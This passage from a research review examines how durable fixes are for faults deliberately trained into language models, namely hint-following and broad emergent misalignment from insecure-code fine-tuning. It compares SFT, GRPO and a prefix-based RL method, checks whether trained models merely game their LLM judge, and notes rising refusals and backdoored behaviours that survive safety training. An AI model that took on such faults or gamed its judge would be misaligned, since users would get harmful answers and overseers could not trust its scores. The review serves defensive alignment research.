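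The second faulty model misbehaves broadly after SFT on the 6,000 insecure-code examples from Betley and colleagues. It gave harmful answers to eight open-ended questions 29.5% of the time. The effect was too weak in Qwen3-4B to be useful, so the main results for this fault come only from GPT-OSS-20B.

To repair the hint-follower, the researchers used 1,000 new questions containing misleading hints, paired with honest reasoning and correct answers. The broad fault has no known trigger, so they used 500 general safety prompts with answers written by Claude Opus 4.6. They then compared their own new method with several kinds of SFT, gradient ascent and GRPO.

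### How PEARL works

The new method, Prefix-Expanded Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (PEARL), addresses a weakness of ordinary RL. Once a model starts most of its answers well, it seldom reaches the middle of a bad answer during training, so it gets little practice in recovering from one. Later fine-tuning may make it start answers badly again.

PEARL has three steps:

1. The faulty model writes 50 answers to each training prompt. A judge, or a simple check of the final answer, picks out the bad ones, and the program stores them.
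2. The model may get a short warm start with SFT. This step is optional.
3. During RL, the model answers each prompt from an empty page and also continues two partly written bad answers. The program cuts each of these off at a random point, up to 256 tokens in for hints and up to 40 for the broad fault. It scores and trains only the text that the model adds.

The program calculates advantages as GRPO does, but separately for each starting point. Suppose a hinted question has the correct answer D, which earns a reward of +1, and the planted answer E, which earns −1. Starting from an empty response, all four rollouts answer D, so their advantages are zero. Starting from a response that already includes "I just noticed the hint says the answer should be (E)", three rollouts recover and answer D, while one answers E. The three recoveries each get an advantage of +0.58, and the failure gets −1.73.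 The model therefore learns to recover from a question that would have given no training signal under ordinary GRPO.

Prefix-SFT, a comparison method, uses the same partly written answers but adds a fixed correction sentence and a prepared good answer. It tests whether seeing bad starts is enough, or whether the model has to work out for itself how to recover from them.

### Results for the hint-follower

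The table shows results for GPT-OSS-20B in percent. The last two columns give the rate of hint-following after new SFT on bad examples.

| Model | Right without hint | Right with hint | Follows hint | After 500 bad examples | After 2,000 bad examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.5 | 43.0 | 26.1 | n/a | n/a |
| Faulty | 45.5 | 14.0 | 70.3 | n/a | n/a |
| SFT | 57.2 | 51.1 | 5.9 | 7.5 | 35.5 |
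| Prefix-SFT | 56.8 | 48.5 | 8.4 | 9.5 | 35.4 |
| GRPO | 56.1 | 50.8 | 6.6 | 9.4 | 36.3 |
| PEARL | 58.7 | 55.4 | 2.0 | 5.8 | 21.8 |

In this experiment, repairs made with ordinary RL were no more durable than those made with SFT. PEARL was clearly better after 2,000 bad examples, although by then the model again followed more than a fifth of the hints. Its immediate lead over SFT was only four or five test questions. Since Prefix-SFT did no better than plain SFT, exposure to bad starts can't explain PEARL's advantage by itself. This fits the earlier finding by Wu and colleagues that SFT on inserted errors teaches models little about recovering from real ones.

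Training on harmless data also brought back some of the fault. After the models were trained on the 6,000 worked solutions, hint-following rose to 11.1% for the SFT model, 12.4% for GRPO and 4.1% for PEARL.

All four repaired models in the table followed hints less often than the original model did, but this may not be entirely an improvement. Every hint in the repair data and the test was wrong, so a model could have learned to reject whichever option the hint named. Including some correct hints would have ruled this out.

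On Qwen3-4B, by contrast, GRPO without a warm start collapsed. The resulting model followed 74.8% of hints and answered only 25.1% of questions correctly without them. Before GRPO, the faulty model had answered 9.7% of hinted questions correctly. If that chance was the same for every question, about two-thirds of its groups of four rollouts would have contained no right answer. With a warm start, hint-following fell to 1.3%, but accuracy without hints was 40.8%, compared with 47.4% after SFT alone. PEARL needed no warm start, and it reduced hint-following to 1.6% with 49.7% accuracy without hints.

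SFT held up best on that model when the later training was heavy. After 500 bad examples, SFT and PEARL were level at about 7.5%, but after 2,000, the SFT model followed far fewer hints than the PEARL model. He et al. attribute this to repair data that directly targeted the known trigger. It isn't clear why the same data gave SFT no such advantage on GPT-OSS-20B.

Further training can also help. Training the collapsed GRPO model on the 6,000 harmless solutions raised its accuracy without hints to 50.8% and lowered its hint-following to 5.2%.

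### Results for the broad fault

RL had a larger advantage when the fault had no known trigger. This table shows the percentage of harmful answers from GPT-OSS-20B before and after new training on insecure code. GRPO and PEARL both had an SFT warm start.

| Model | Before | After 2,000 examples | After 18,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, never faulty | 1.45 | 13.31 | 26.52 |
| SFT on safety answers | 3.83 | 7.21 | 14.82 |
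| Prefix-SFT | 1.56 | 5.12 | 12.54 |
| SFT on secure code | 4.58 | 11.29 | 16.84 |
| GRPO | 3.15 | 4.30 | 6.28 |
| PEARL | 1.02 | 1.15 | 1.67 |

The 18,000 examples are three passes through the same 6,000. Even the SFT repairs left the model harder to corrupt than the original, which had never been faulty. This seems to conflict with *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), which reports that models adapt faster to data similar to their earlier training data, even after realignment. But that study compared longer first exposures with shorter ones, and safety training may add resistance that outweighs the effect.

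The gap between GRPO and PEARL in this table overstates the benefit of the bad starts. The warm start made GRPO less durable. Without the warm start, GRPO's rate of harmful answers after 18,000 examples was 3.22%. PEARL also samples three times as many answers per prompt. When GRPO sampled the same number, 24, its rate fell to 1.50%, compared with 0.12% for PEARL without a warm start, or about 12 harmful answers in 800 for GRPO and one for PEARL. PEARL still did better, but most of the original difference in percentage points came from the warm start and the number of samples. On Qwen3-8B, plain GRPO stayed at or below about 2% even after 30,000 examples, which left PEARL little room to improve on it.

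Further training on harmless data did not bring the broad fault back. After training on the worked solutions, the rate of harmful answers was below 1% for every method tested, and the SFT model's rate fell from 3.62% to 0.88%.

PEARL also preserved abilities best. On the exam questions without hints, the repaired model scored 53.3%, compared with 55.2% for the original.

### Checking the judge

GPT-4o-mini supplied both the reward during RL and the grades afterwards, so the models trained with GRPO and PEARL might only have learned to produce answers that it scores well. To check, He et al. had three other models regrade the answers. These are the percentages of harmful answers after training on 18,000 insecure-code examples.

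| Judge | SFT | GRPO | PEARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.82 | 6.28 | 1.67 |
| Qwen3-235B | 13.28 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-30B | 17.12 | 13.25 | 0.13 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 13.28 | 9.52 | 0.25 |

They also ran PEARL with two of these models providing the reward and kept GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Harmful answers never exceeded 0.25%. On 48 further questions not used in training, the rates after 18,000 examples were 10.4% for SFT, 5.9% for GRPO and 2.0% for PEARL.

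This is good evidence that PEARL did not exploit a quirk of one judge, but all the judges are language models and could miss the same problems. The scoring also gives a refusal 80 points out of 100 and counts an answer as harmful only below 30, so a model that refused everything would never be counted as harmful. PEARL's average of 87.5 or more shows that it did not refuse everything, but does not rule out a rise in refusals.

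The hint-follower was also checked separately for right answers whose reasoning still pointed to the planted option. On 30 hinted questions, these made up 33% of the faulty model's right answers, at most 7% after any of the repairs, and almost none after PEARL.

### Fast realignment

Some repairs of the insecure-code fault need very little data. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a misbehaving GPT-4o on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each, or 140 examples (the paper gives 120). Harmful answers fell to 0.1%, a single ambiguous case. After 35 steps on correct health advice instead, 0.5% of answers were harmful.

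At the end of training, the model repaired with secure code wrote less insecure code than the one repaired with health advice. Wang and colleagues suggest that data from the original subject reverse more of the fault itself, while data from another subject mainly suppress its spread. On a wider set of tests, some misbehaviour had not returned to its original level after 180 steps. The researchers warn that other kinds of misbehaviour may be harder to remove.

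They did not test whether the repair lasted, but He and colleagues tested a version of it that used all 6,000 secure examples (the "SFT on secure code" row above). It was among the less durable repairs, so a repair that works quickly does not necessarily last.

Similar results exist for smaller models. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) realigned Qwen2.5-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B with many combinations of bad and good data, and most combinations left little misbehaviour.

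Fast realignment can also result partly from incidental differences in the data. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained Qwen2.5-14B first on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The model recovered within 40 safe examples and seemed to resist the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, the second round made the model misbehave again. Tests of durability therefore need good and bad examples that differ only in the behaviour under study.

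### RL on beneficial traits

A developer could instead try to make a model resistant before any fault appears. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI trained a model on realistic conversations that call for traits such as honesty, caution and openness to correction. The conversations covered 12 fields, and the reward depended on criteria written for each one. These conversations made up 5% of the RL data, and ordinary tasks made up the rest.

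This model scored higher on 44 of 53 tests of safe and beneficial behaviour than a model given the same amount of ordinary RL, with an average gain of 9.1 points. The reward seems to have mattered more than the conversations, because training on the same conversations with a reward for general helpfulness did not significantly improve scores on ten representative tests.

They then fine-tuned the model to give bad medical advice. The table compares the drop in its scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, with the drop for a model from before RL.

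| Test | Drop in the model before RL | Drop after beneficial-trait RL |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's behaviour rules | 0.27 | 0.16 |

A model given beneficial-trait RL still learned to give bad medical advice when it was later trained to do so, but the damage spread much less to other subjects than in a model without this RL. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary RL might have given the same protection. They compared the two kinds of RL only with harmful prompts, not with further training. When a prompt told the models to act as a bad medical adviser, the average score fell by 0.25 for models given ordinary RL and by 0.12 for those given beneficial-trait RL.

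The training made the model somewhat more cautious. Refusals rose from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chat and from 13.2% to 23.9% in the safety tests. Most of the improvement on those tests remained when the researchers counted only questions that both models answered. Scores in science, mathematics and coding rose or stayed about the same.

### Faults and training that remain untested

The repair experiments used fairly small models with faults that researchers had recently added through brief SFT. A prior from pretraining, such as the expectation that dogs have four legs, is supported by far more data, so it may be harder to remove and quicker to return. None of these studies tested whether a repaired false fact, a corrected card rule or a better reading of images lasted through further training. The insecure-code fault may not be typical of large models' problems, since *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*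 (2026) found it consistently in only two of 12 open models.

The faults were also easy to provoke and recognise. PEARL needs a supply of bad answers and a judge that can identify them, and its stored answers contain only the failures that one faulty model produced. If a fault were rare or subtle, PEARL would have far fewer identifiable bad answers to use. The planted behaviours that survived safety training in the 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues are a harder case, and nobody has reported using PEARL on them.

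These durability tests all used SFT for the later training. Developers often finish with RL, which may disturb repairs less. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) found that RL with verifiable rewards changed models' existing safety behaviour much less than SFT did. But RL with a flawed verifier could directly reward the original error.

Longer training could also change the results. The method in *BLOCK-EM* (2026) restricts certain internal features during fine-tuning to prevent the kind of misbehaviour seen after training on insecure code. It worked for one pass through the data, but the misbehaviour returned with more passes, apparently through other features in the same layer.
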